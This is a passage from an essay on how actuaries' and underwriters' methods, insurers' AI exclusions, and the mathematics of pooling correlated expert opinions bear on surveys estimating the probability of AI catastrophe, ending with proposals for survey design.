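Actuaries estimate future losses mainly from past ones, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so their training doesn't help them estimate the probability of one better than anyone else. But it teaches them to ask how large a loss could get and whether one event could hit many victims at once. Insurers have already acted on those questions by refusing to cover some AI risks, but it's hard to infer from a refusal or a high price how likely they think a disaster is.

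### How an actuary estimates a rare loss

Actuaries' basic method is to multiply how often a loss happens (its frequency) by how much it costs (its severity). *Risk you can price, uncertainty you cannot*, published by the reinsurer Gen Re (a company that insures insurers), gives an invented example. An insurer covers 10,000 medium-sized companies against cyber incidents. Each year about 2% of the companies have an incident, at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer expects 200 incidents and $50 million in losses, or $5,000 per policy.

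Severity is often harder to estimate than frequency, because a few huge losses can make up most of the total. If 99 incidents cost $100,000 each and one costs $50 million, the average is $599,000. An insurer that had seen only the 99 would put the average at $100,000 and charge far too little.

A single customer's record is usually too short to rely on, so actuaries combine it with a prior estimate, often the base rate among similar customers. They call this credibility weighting:

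estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × prior estimate, where Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of years on record, and k is the number of years at which the record counts as much as the prior. Suppose a hospital had a serious cyber incident in three of the last ten years, similar hospitals have one in 10% of years, and k is 20. Then Z is 10/(10 + 20), or one third, and the estimate is one third of 30% plus two thirds of 10%, or 16.7%. If the hospital had 80 years of records with the same incident rate, Z would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 26%.

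Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, point out that this is equivalent to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief based on evidence. It therefore needs a starting belief, or prior. For AI catastrophe, n is close to zero. Chatbots based on large language models have been in wide use for about four years without causing a catastrophe. The table shows what three actuaries with different priors would conclude from those four years if they trust their priors a lot (k = 100) or much less (k = 10).

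| Prior yearly probability of catastrophe | Estimate with k = 100 | Estimate with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0096% | 0.0071% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.71% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.1% |

Four quiet years lower every estimate by the same proportion, so the highest is still 1,000 times the lowest, and the record does not help decide between them. Even this adjustment relies too heavily on the record, because the AI of 2022 is a poor guide to the AI of 2030.

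An actuary would have to get the prior from somewhere else, such as the accident record of another technology or the opinions of AI researchers. Choosing between them takes judgement, and Hogarth and Kunreuther found that the literature for actuaries' professional exams gave little insight into pricing when probabilities are unclear. An actuary who took the prior from an existing AI survey would more or less repeat the survey's answer, and a panel that included that actuary would count the survey twice.

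### Why a premium is not a probability

Insurance premiums have to pay for more than expected claims, so they don't directly show how likely insurers think a claim is. If a company pays $20,000 for $1 million of cover, the insurer doesn't necessarily think there is a 2% chance of a claim.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies $1 million of cover each against a failure of their AI systems, and its best estimate is that each has a 1% chance of a claim this year. The expected loss is $10,000 per policy. Because the insurer doesn't trust the 1%, it adds an ambiguity loading of $5,000, half the expected loss. It also spends $3,000 per policy on sales and administration, and it needs capital in reserve for bad years, on which its investors want a return of 8% a year.

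The amount of capital depends on whether the failures are connected. If they are independent, the insurer expects ten claims, and more than 19 would arrive in fewer than one year in 200. It therefore needs $9 million beyond the $10 million it expects to pay. If all the companies use the same AI model and fail together, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, and the insurer needs $990 million beyond the expected loss. (The example ignores the loadings, which would reduce the capital needed a little.)

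| Part of the premium | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Ambiguity loading | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of capital | $720 | $79,200 |
| Expenses | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total premium | $18,720 | $97,200 |

The insurer's best estimate of the chance of a claim was 1% in both cases, but someone who divided the premium by the payout would infer an estimate of 1.9% in one case and 9.7% in the other.

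Correlation alone can also lead an insurer to refuse cover. Suppose this insurer has only $300 million of capital and will not accept more than a 0.5% yearly chance of going bankrupt. If all 1,000 companies fail together, it owes $1 billion. To survive that, it would have to collect $700 million in premiums, or $700,000 from each company for $1 million of cover against a loss with a 1% chance of happening. Nobody would buy that, so the insurer would sell about 300 policies or none. It would refuse even if it knew the probability exactly. An outsider could infer from the refusal only that the insurer was not confident that the yearly chance was below 0.5%.

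Premiums contain even less information about the worst outcomes. A policy pays up to a limit, so an insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten or a thousand times that limit. Nobody would be left to make a claim after human extinction, so premiums could not reflect any views an underwriter has about it.

Ambiguity loadings have several justifications. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe the "winner's curse": when nobody knows the true probability, the insurer that underestimates it most offers the lowest price and gets most of the customers. Charging extra helps protect an insurer from this. *Ambiguity and insurance* (Dietz and Walker, 2016) explains the loading as a result of the need to avoid bankruptcy. In its model, an insurer maximises profit while keeping its chance of ruin low, and considers how much estimates of that chance differ. If some experts put the chance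 of a disaster at 0.3% a year and others at 2%, a cautious insurer will hold capital as if the higher figure might be right.

### What actuaries charge when the probability is vague

Hogarth and Kunreuther measured these loadings by sending a questionnaire to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America, 42% of whom gave usable answers. Each actuary had to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a one-year warranty for a part that would cost $100 to repair. The researchers varied the chance of a breakdown and the number of computers sold. Some actuaries read that experts agreed on the probability, and others read that the experts disagreed and the figure was only a best estimate. In some versions the parts failed independently, and in others a manufacturing flaw meant that either all would fail or none would.

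*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) gives the median answers for 100,000 computers as dollars of cover per dollar of premium. The figures below are those answers converted into prices per computer.

| Best estimate of breakdown | Expected cost | Independent, clear probability | Independent, vague probability | All or none, clear probability | All or none, vague probability |
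|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

When the probability was clear, actuaries charged close to the expected cost. When it was vague and all the parts could fail together, they charged about $11 for a risk with an expected cost of $1. Each price comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, so the exact figures are unreliable, but vagueness and correlation raised prices across the whole survey. The markup over expected cost was proportionally largest for the smallest probabilities. AI catastrophe also has a small, vague probability and correlated losses.

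Six actuaries refused to insure at any price, and five of them were responding to the version in which the probability was vague and the failures were connected. Another actuary, who discussed that version in detail with the researchers, was inclined either to refuse or to charge nearly as much as the warranty could pay out.

Standard economic theory doesn't predict all of this. If either every part fails or none does, only the overall chance of failure should matter, and an insurer that gives two experts equal weight should treat "one says 10%, the other says 30%" like a firm 20%. The actuaries charged more anyway, and they seem to have set the extra amount more by rule of thumb than by calculation. Of the 70 who explained their reasoning, 20 charged the expected cost, 15 multiplied it by an explicit safety factor, and five used a formula based on how widely losses might vary. The other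 30 worked out the expected cost and then wrote down a higher price without explaining the difference.

Actuaries who are used to adding a margin to prices could also add one to the probabilities they give in AI surveys. The experiment doesn't show that they do, since the researchers supplied the best estimate and asked only for a price. But an organiser who surveys actuaries should ask for their best estimate with no safety margin, and perhaps separately for the figure they would use to set reserves.

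### Underwriters, reinsurers and disagreeing experts

Underwriters, who decide whether to sell the policy, add a margin of their own. *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes* (Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues, 1995) reports a survey of them. The researchers approached 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. In one scenario, an underground tank of toxic chemicals had a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000.

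| What the underwriters knew about the tank | Implied premium |
|---|---|
| Clear probability, known loss | $17,500 |
| Vague probability, known loss | $27,000 |
| Clear probability, uncertain loss | $24,400 |
| Vague probability, uncertain loss | $32,300 |

A vague probability raised the premium by about half. Uncertainty about the size of the loss also raised it, although the best estimate stayed at $1 million. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that these extra margins can compound, because an underwriter may not realise that the actuary has already added one. If each adds 50%, the premium is 2.25 times the expected loss, even though neither has changed their estimate of the probability.

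Only 9% of 1,390 reinsurance specialists answered a third survey, so the researchers also interviewed some of them. Reinsurers tended to sell cover at a higher price when experts disagreed about a probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse when they suspected they were missing something important or couldn't tell how good their information was. An insurer considering a leading AI company faces both problems, because experts disagree about the danger and the company knows far more about its unreleased models than the insurer does.

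*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) looks more closely at disagreement. In 2008, 80 American insurance professionals, 52 of them actuaries, were asked to price cover for homes that could suffer $100,000 of damage from fire, flood or a hurricane. They were given estimates of the yearly chance of damage from two modelling firms. Either both firms said 1%, both said between 0.5% and 2%, or one said 0.5% and the other 2%. The typical premium was $1,281 when both firms said 1%. It was 25% higher ($1,596) when both gave the range, and 30% higher ($1,668) when they disagreed.

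Much of this increase could come from insurers averaging the two ends of the range. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, and using it would raise an insurer's expected loss per home by 25%, from $1,000 to $1,250. The premium for the agreed range is 28% above $1,250, the same margin as for the agreed figure. Cabantous and colleagues ran a second test to allow for averaging, but they put the midpoint at $1,125, which is too low. Hogarth and Kunreuther's results are better evidence of a true ambiguity loading, because their actuaries had a stated best estimate in every version.

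An earlier study of French actuaries by Cabantous suggested that insurers dislike conflicting estimates more than an agreed range. Across all three hazards, the American study found no significant difference. But it found that insurers' trust in the modelling firms depended on the hazard. For house fires, 44% thought that at least one firm had done poor work when the two disagreed, compared with 15% when they agreed. For hurricanes, disagreement did not make insurers more suspicious, and 52% found it unusual for the firms to agree on a precise figure. Actuaries might be similarly suspicious of a single confident probability of AI catastrophe.

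Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, argues that the usual methods of pricing catastrophe insurance ignore ambiguity in the models they use. This is compatible with the experiments if people use their judgement to add the margin after the model has produced its figure.

### Insurers write AI out of their policies

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims would probably increase. WR Berkley's exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

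Standard exclusions followed in January 2026. Verisk, which supplies much of the American insurance industry's policy wording, had written forms that insurers can attach to general liability policies, the kind that cover businesses when they injure people or damage property. The broadest form removes cover for any injury or damage arising out of generative AI. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use Verisk's forms or their own versions (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

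*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of such filings across the United States by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were already in force. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to the damage.

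These numbers overstate how far insurers have withdrawn. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states may create 40 records, and a filing lets it use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. Big "I" Virtual University's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a prediction that 95% of insurers would adopt the forms immediately. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says nobody may know how widely insurers use the forms until customers renew their policies.

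The exclusions also have little to do with catastrophe. A general liability insurer worries about a chatbot that defames somebody or a faulty design that injures a worker. It may exclude such claims because it expects a lot of them, can't tell how many to expect, or never charged for them. Insurers call this last problem "silent AI", meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI and leave insurers and policyholders to dispute coverage after a loss.

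### A limit instead of a probability

Gen Re gives an example closer to the concerns of AI risk surveys. In it, 4,000 of an insurer's 10,000 customers use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody tampers with the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way in for attackers. No insurer has a record of such an event. Gen Re argues that its probability is impossible to estimate, rather than low, and that a pricing model will produce a figure anyway, based on an assumption.

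The insurer can still calculate the most it could lose from the number of customers and the limit on each policy. Each policy pays up to $2 million, so 4,000 claims could cost up to $8 billion, compared with $150 million a year in premiums. If the policies pay at most $100,000 each for losses that start with a shared software supplier, the same event costs at most $400 million, or about 2.7 times the yearly premiums. Reinsurers limit their own losses in a similar way, often to about three times the premiums they receive.

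A forecasting panel that estimates a 1% chance of a disaster must have some idea of how many victims one failure could reach, but it seldom has to write that down. Insurers have a financial reason to map which customers depend on which supplier, and such a map would help anyone estimate how large an AI disaster could get. It would be less useful for estimating whether one will happen. Gen Re acknowledges that it can also miss suppliers that customers don't know they depend on.

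Lloyd's of London already deals with one extreme risk through policy wording, by requiring standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks. This requirement is not evidence that Lloyd's considers such attacks especially likely or unlikely.

### New cover and the people who sell it

Other insurers see a business opportunity. Munich Re and Armilla, an AI insurance specialist that sells cover through Lloyd's, have introduced policies for generative AI. S&P Global reports that the start-up Testudo wants to enter the market early, while larger insurers are limiting their exposure. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI, while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

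Almost everyone who comments on this market also has something to sell. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports the view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. That view comes from Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters the evidence they need to price AI. Trades Coverage, which counted the exclusions, sells insurance. Insurers have a reason to describe AI losses as potentially enormous if they want regulators to approve an exclusion or customers to buy a separate AI policy. But an insurer that sells AI policies must also believe it can pay the claims, so its willingness to sell them is mild evidence that it considers ordinary AI losses manageable.

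Insurance buyers are worried about the largest losses too. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company's insurance had also not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The warning concerns how much money insurers have, so it doesn't indicate how likely such an incident is. Companies also list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

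Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that AI companies insure each other through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would enforce safety standards and review incidents. Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also employs the only insurance worker identifiable in the MIT Delphi. Decades earlier, Kunreuther and colleagues had noticed that each potential member of such a scheme tends to believe it is the safest and doesn't want to pay for the others' mistakes. A mutual with a handful of members building similar systems would also be extremely exposed to correlated losses.

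Excluding AI from coverage may also do harm. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the American government to help develop a market for AI insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should reward careful customers instead of excluding everyone. That would also produce knowledge that AI surveys lack, because insurers that inspect their customers' AI systems and pay their claims learn much more than insurers that exclude AI about what goes wrong and how much it costs.

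### Nuclear power and terrorism

Insurers have refused to cover other new dangers, and the example of nuclear power shows that a refusal reveals little about probability. In the 1950s, American electricity companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but insurers could not offer nearly enough cover for a major accident. Their pools together offered $60 million per plant, while a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. That year, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability and added $500 million of government cover.

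When insurers first covered American nuclear reactors, they had almost no accident record to work from, as with AI today. They didn't have to settle on the probability of an accident, because they based the amount of coverage on how much they could afford to lose. No American reactor accident has since used up the private insurance available for it. This doesn't prove that the insurers were too cautious, because several decades without a very rare accident is weak evidence about its probability.

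Insurers' record on terrorism is less flattering. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial property policies without charging separately for it. The attacks that month cost them more than $30 billion, and within months many insurers had excluded terrorism, with the approval of regulators in most states. They resumed selling the cover after Congress, at the end of 2002, required them to offer it and promised that the government would pay a large share of the losses from a major attack.

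The new law brought the cover back by reducing the most that an insurer could lose, even though it did not make attacks less likely. The episode also counts against treating insurers as good forecasters of unprecedented events. They had included cover for an attack on this scale for free because nothing like it was in their records, and many withdrew it after the attack happened. The worry about silent AI is that insurers have again been giving away cover for losses they have no record of.

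### Rankings of emerging risks

Insurers and actuaries publish regular surveys about emerging risks. The Society of Actuaries surveys risk managers, and the insurers Allianz and AXA ask business and risk specialists about their main concerns. Swiss Re publishes assessments by its own specialists. All of these now cover AI, but they mostly rank concerns or sort them by likely impact and rarely give probabilities.

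Nobody can turn a ranking of risks into a probability, just as nobody can with the worries of security chiefs and chief executives. If 40% of respondents choose AI as one of their top risks, they may all think it has a 90% chance of causing a small loss, or a 1% chance of causing a ruinous one. AI can also rise in the ranking because people have become less worried about something else.

### Attention to ruin

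Actuaries would probably have more influence on which outcomes a panel considers. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so actuaries spend much of their time studying outcomes that other people dismiss as too unlikely. Planetary Solvency, a January 2025 report by the British actuaries' professional body and the University of Exeter, applied this approach to the climate. It warned that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090 if governments did not act, and criticised economic models that predict a loss of only a few per cent.

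An economist can object that the 50% loss describes a severe scenario and doesn't come from a model of how people and businesses adapt. The economist can add that a government needs to know the loss's probability to weigh it against the cost of acting. Actuaries can reply, as Keen and colleagues do, that economists leave out tipping points. The same dispute divided Nordhaus's panel, and the actuaries side with the natural scientists.

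The actuaries' approach matters most when a panel reports only a median. Suppose there is a 95% chance of losing 3% of output and a 5% chance of losing half. The median loss is 3%, and the average is 5.35%. Almost half of that average comes from the larger loss, which the median does not reflect. An actuary on an AI panel would want that outcome reported separately, along with what it would take to survive it.

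Applying the insurers' standard to AI still requires a probability. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid, which averages about 0.2% a year and is within the limit of one year in 200. The MIT Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, which averages about 4.7% a year, more than nine times the limit. The two panels defined catastrophe differently, and an actuary could insist that they agree on a definition. The standard may also be too lenient for AI, because it is meant to stop insurance companies from going bankrupt, and one year in 200 would be an alarming rate for an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

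## How far could a new group move the combined estimate, and how could this be tested?

Adding a profession usually moves a pooled estimate by much less than the gap between its estimate and the existing panel's, because the new group gets only part of the weight. Suppose a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and underwriters who put it at 10% join with 20% of the weight. A fifth community would get that weight in LEAP if all five were weighted equally, as its four communities are now. The mean rises to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, while pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.6%. The table also shows the results if the underwriters' estimate is 0.1%.

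| Newcomers' answer | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.82% | 0.63% |

High estimates from newcomers can move the mean much further than low ones. It would fall only to 0.8% if the underwriters said zero, but it would rise to 20.8% if they were certain of disaster. With the geometric mean of odds, a tenfold disagreement in either direction changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

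How far a new group can move the median depends on how much the old panel disagreed. If 20 underwriters join 80 panellists and all answer above the new median, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the old panel's answers (0.5/0.8), whether the underwriters say 10% or 90%. If they all answer below it, the median moves to the 37.5th percentile. Suppose the old panel's median was 1%, a quarter of its members said 4% or more, and its answers followed a bell curve on a log-odds scale. The underwriters could then raise the median to about 1.9% or lower it to about 0.5%. If every panellist had said 1%, the underwriters could not move the median at all.

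In a survey without such weights, a group counts only in proportion to its size. Insurers, banks, security organisations and infrastructure operators employ about 4% of the MIT Delphi panellists whose affiliations are public. If newcomers made up 4% of a panel and answered 10%, they would raise the mean from 1% to 1.36%.

### When disagreement improves the average

Whether such a shift makes the estimate more accurate depends on an identity that holds for any set of numerical answers:

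squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between each person's answer and the average answer. To prove the identity, let y be the truth, p one person's answer and m the average answer. That person's error is p − y = (p − m) + (m − y), and squaring it gives

(p − y)² = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

When this is averaged over everyone, the first term on the right becomes the spread. The middle term disappears because the distances above and below an average cancel out. The last term, the squared error of the average, is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change. The average squared error therefore equals the spread plus the squared error of the average, and moving the spread to the other side gives the identity. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the same result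 for answers with unequal weights. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, later work extended it to other ways of scoring forecasts.

The combined estimate's squared error can therefore never exceed the members' average squared error. Recruiting people who disagree doesn't necessarily make the combined estimate more accurate, though, because the newcomers also change that average. Suppose the question is what percentage of water companies will lose control of their pumps to hackers next year. As before, the old panel says 1% and newcomers with a fifth of the weight say 10%.

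| In squared percentage points | If the truth is 3% | If the truth is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Old panel's squared error | 4 | 0.25 |
| Average squared error with newcomers | 13 | 14.65 |
| Spread with newcomers | 12.96 | 12.96 |
| Squared error of the new average | 0.04 | 1.69 |

The newcomers add the same spread to the forecasts whether the true value is 3% or 1.5%. If it is 3%, including them almost eliminates the combined estimate's error, even though their own estimate is off by seven percentage points and the old panel's by only two. If it is 1.5%, including them makes the error nearly seven times as large.

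Newcomers improve the average only if their answer is on the same side of the old panel's 1% as the truth and doesn't overshoot the truth by too much. With a fifth of the weight, they can overshoot by a lot. If the truth is 3%, any answer between 1% and 21% improves the average, and if it is 1.5%, any answer between 1% and 6% does. If the truth is below 1%, every answer above 1% makes the average worse.

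Advocates of diversity sometimes overlook this condition. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the social scientist Scott Page for arguing that a large spread implies a small error. In its counterexample, the spread more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested the claim on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions of American economic indicators. The combined forecast tended to be worse when the forecasters disagreed more, perhaps because periods that are harder to predict produce both more disagreement and more error.

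### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Large panels can look more reliable than they are. If 300 people read the same reports and make the same mistake, averaging their answers won't remove it. To measure this, suppose that every expert's error has the same variance, v, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the average error of n experts is then v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For k experts with unrelated errors, it would be v/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent experts:

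effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 50 experts | 300 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A panel of similar experts is worth at most 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows this limit for panels of language models. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 similar experts count as about two independent ones, and another 3,000 would add almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits for normally distributed errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described them as "remarkably low".

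A second pool of 300 people whose errors are unrelated to the first pool's would double the effective number of independent experts to about four. The second pool could be much smaller, because 30 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 already count as 1.9 independent experts, but it needs enough weight in the combined estimate. If 30 security engineers join 300 AI researchers and everyone has one vote, the combined panel counts as 2.4 independent experts. Giving the engineers 20% of the weight raises this to 2.9, and giving them half raises it to 3.9. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) likewise finds that when experts fall into independent clusters, the best method is to average each cluster first and then combine the averages.

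Two professions are unlikely to make completely unrelated errors. If the correlation is 0.5 within each pool of 300 and 0.3 between the pools, the two pools together count as about 2.5 independent forecasters, only a quarter more than the 2 that one pool counts as. This also assumes that the newcomers are as accurate as the old panel. If they are less accurate, the organiser has to trade accuracy against diversity. In the *Optimal Forecasting Groups* model, a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, and a large group mostly of the type whose members' errors are least correlated with each other. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that the trade-off between accuracy and diversity is linear for large groups. The case for admitting a profession whose members forecast slightly worse but make different mistakes is therefore stronger for a panel of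 300 than for a panel of 10.

None of these changes will remove an error that every profession shares. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) splits the expected squared error of an average into the square of the shared bias, plus the forecasters' own variance, minus their diversity. Diversity doesn't reduce the shared bias. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve similarly trained judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging reduces the random noise in their judgements to 29% of one judge's, but it removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, so the result looks consistent but is almost as biased as a single judge's.

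### How closely do experts' errors match?

Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in Delft University of Technology's large database of expert panels. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations between one expert's own answers. Where experts' answers were correlated, methods that accounted for this produced better forecasts than methods that treated the experts as independent.

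Correlations between experts' errors can differ a lot even within one small panel. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) used seed questions to compare three experts' errors. The first and second experts' errors had a correlation of −0.63, so one tended to be too high when the other was too low, while the second and third experts tended to err in the same direction. Such figures are imprecise, because with ten questions, two experts with unrelated errors would show a correlation of at least 0.63 in either direction about one time in 20.

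Economic forecasting also provides indirect evidence. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports that averaging more of the professional forecasters in the American survey improves accuracy, but that the gains shrink sharply as the number grows. This would happen even if the forecasters' errors were unrelated, but the gains run out sooner when forecasters share errors.

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, modelled why experts give similar answers and found that a central factor is how closely the available pieces of evidence are related to each other. An AI researcher may rely on test scores and an economist on company investment, but if scores and investment have been rising together, the two will reach similar conclusions without having read the same material. An incident responder who has watched AI-assisted attacks fail has evidence that doesn't follow that trend,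 and so adds much more independent information than a responder who relies on test scores.

Nobody can calculate the correlation for AI catastrophe directly, because there are no outcomes from which to measure errors. A panel's disagreement doesn't reveal it either, because forecasters may agree perfectly even if all their estimates are ten times too low. Groups have sometimes been wrong together. For example, all of LEAP's groups were probably wrong about the length of software tasks that AI would complete. So the correlation is probably well above zero for AI progress, but it may be different for the damage AI could do.

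### One input, or one missing scenario

A profession can influence the combined estimate far more if it answers only the part of the question it knows about. Suppose a panel estimates the chance that an AI-assisted attack on water supplies will cause a catastrophe by 2035. The panel gives a 50% chance that AI will be capable of such an attack, a 20% chance that someone then succeeds with it, and a 10% chance that the water stays off long enough for a catastrophe, which multiply to 1%. Water engineers accept the first two figures but put the third at 1%, because they know how much water the tanks hold and how quickly crews can open valves by hand. With their figure, the estimate falls to 0.1%.

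If the engineers join the panel with 20% of the weight and answer only the headline question, the mean falls from 1% to 0.82%. If they alone estimate the third figure, the result falls to 0.1%. The same knowledge therefore lowers the estimate by less than a fifth or by nine tenths, depending on how the panel uses it. But when only the engineers estimate the third figure, no other profession's estimates can offset their errors, so a tenfold error in that figure would make the result wrong by a factor of ten.

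Dividing the question among professions can also hide connections between its parts. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most current risk models assume that inputs are independent, but an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

A new group's largest contribution may be a scenario that nobody else listed, which more estimates of the listed scenarios would not reveal. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop argued that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. For example, if a model has four scenarios, each with a 0.2% chance per year, the total is about 0.8%. If an operator points out a fifth with a 0.4% chance, the total rises by half, to about 1.2%.

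Somebody has to choose the scenarios, because no model can include them all. Murray and colleagues look at combinations of attacker, target and method of attack and model the most relevant ones. They think a more systematic search for hazards could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI drew up its list of nine attacks with the help of four cybersecurity experts from different backgrounds. One power engineer or underwriter in that group could have had more influence than dozens in the later survey. Jackson and colleagues note that there is no objective standard for when a list is long enough, even in cybersecurity, where researchers have detailed catalogues of attacks.

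### A direct comparison

In the large AI risk surveys, the missing professions have not yet answered the same questions as the groups usually surveyed. Researchers could put identical questions to AI researchers, economists, security engineers, operators, actuaries and underwriters in one study, but all six groups would have to answer at the same time. Reusing the published data from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study would be cheaper than surveying AI researchers again. But AI has changed a great deal since late 2025, so the comparison couldn't separate differences between professions from the effects of a year of news.

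The required number of people depends on how small a difference the organisers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 63 people in each group.

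People disagree so much about catastrophe that half a standard deviation can be a large gap. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, half of one is a factor of about three, such as 1% versus 3%. Detecting a gap between 1% and 2% would take about 175 people per group. Six groups also make 15 pairs, and testing every pair raises the chance of a false positive. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the organisers could recruit about 115 people per group, which is enough to detect a gap of half a standard deviation, or announce in advance the few comparisons that interest them most.

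Adding the missing professions to an existing panel would be cheaper. LEAP has 339 experts, and comparing all of them with one new profession would need only about 35 newcomers to detect the same difference of half a standard deviation. But this comparison can't show whether the newcomers resemble a particular group of experts, such as the economists.

### What to ask

The first question should be open-ended. Before seeing anyone else's list, participants would describe how they think AI could cause a disaster in the area they know best. If they saw a list first, most would probably comment on it instead of thinking of something new. The organisers could then count the scenarios that only one profession raised and have all the groups estimate them.

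The probability questions should separate AI capabilities, the chance of harm once AI has them, and the size of the loss, including how long recovery takes. They should also cover several sizes of disaster and several dates. Participants would then rank a few safeguards by how much each would reduce the risk. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models can give different estimates of yearly damage but identify the same safeguard as the most effective, which may be more useful to a government than matching damage estimates.

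Some newcomers may give low estimates because they know little about AI. The organisers could randomly choose half of each group to read a short briefing on current AI systems before answering, and give it to the others afterwards. If the briefing removes the difference between operators and AI researchers, the difference came from the operators' lack of knowledge about AI. If the difference remains, the operators' work is a more likely source. The briefing should describe what AI systems can do without quoting anyone's estimate of the risk, to avoid anchoring.

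Everyone would answer once in private and again after discussion, as in the IDEA protocol. The private answers would show how much the professions differ. For the discussion, the organisers could randomly assign some people to single-profession groups and others to mixed groups. If underwriters in mixed groups persuade AI researchers to change their answers, the underwriters' influence is larger than their share of the votes.

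### Questions with answers

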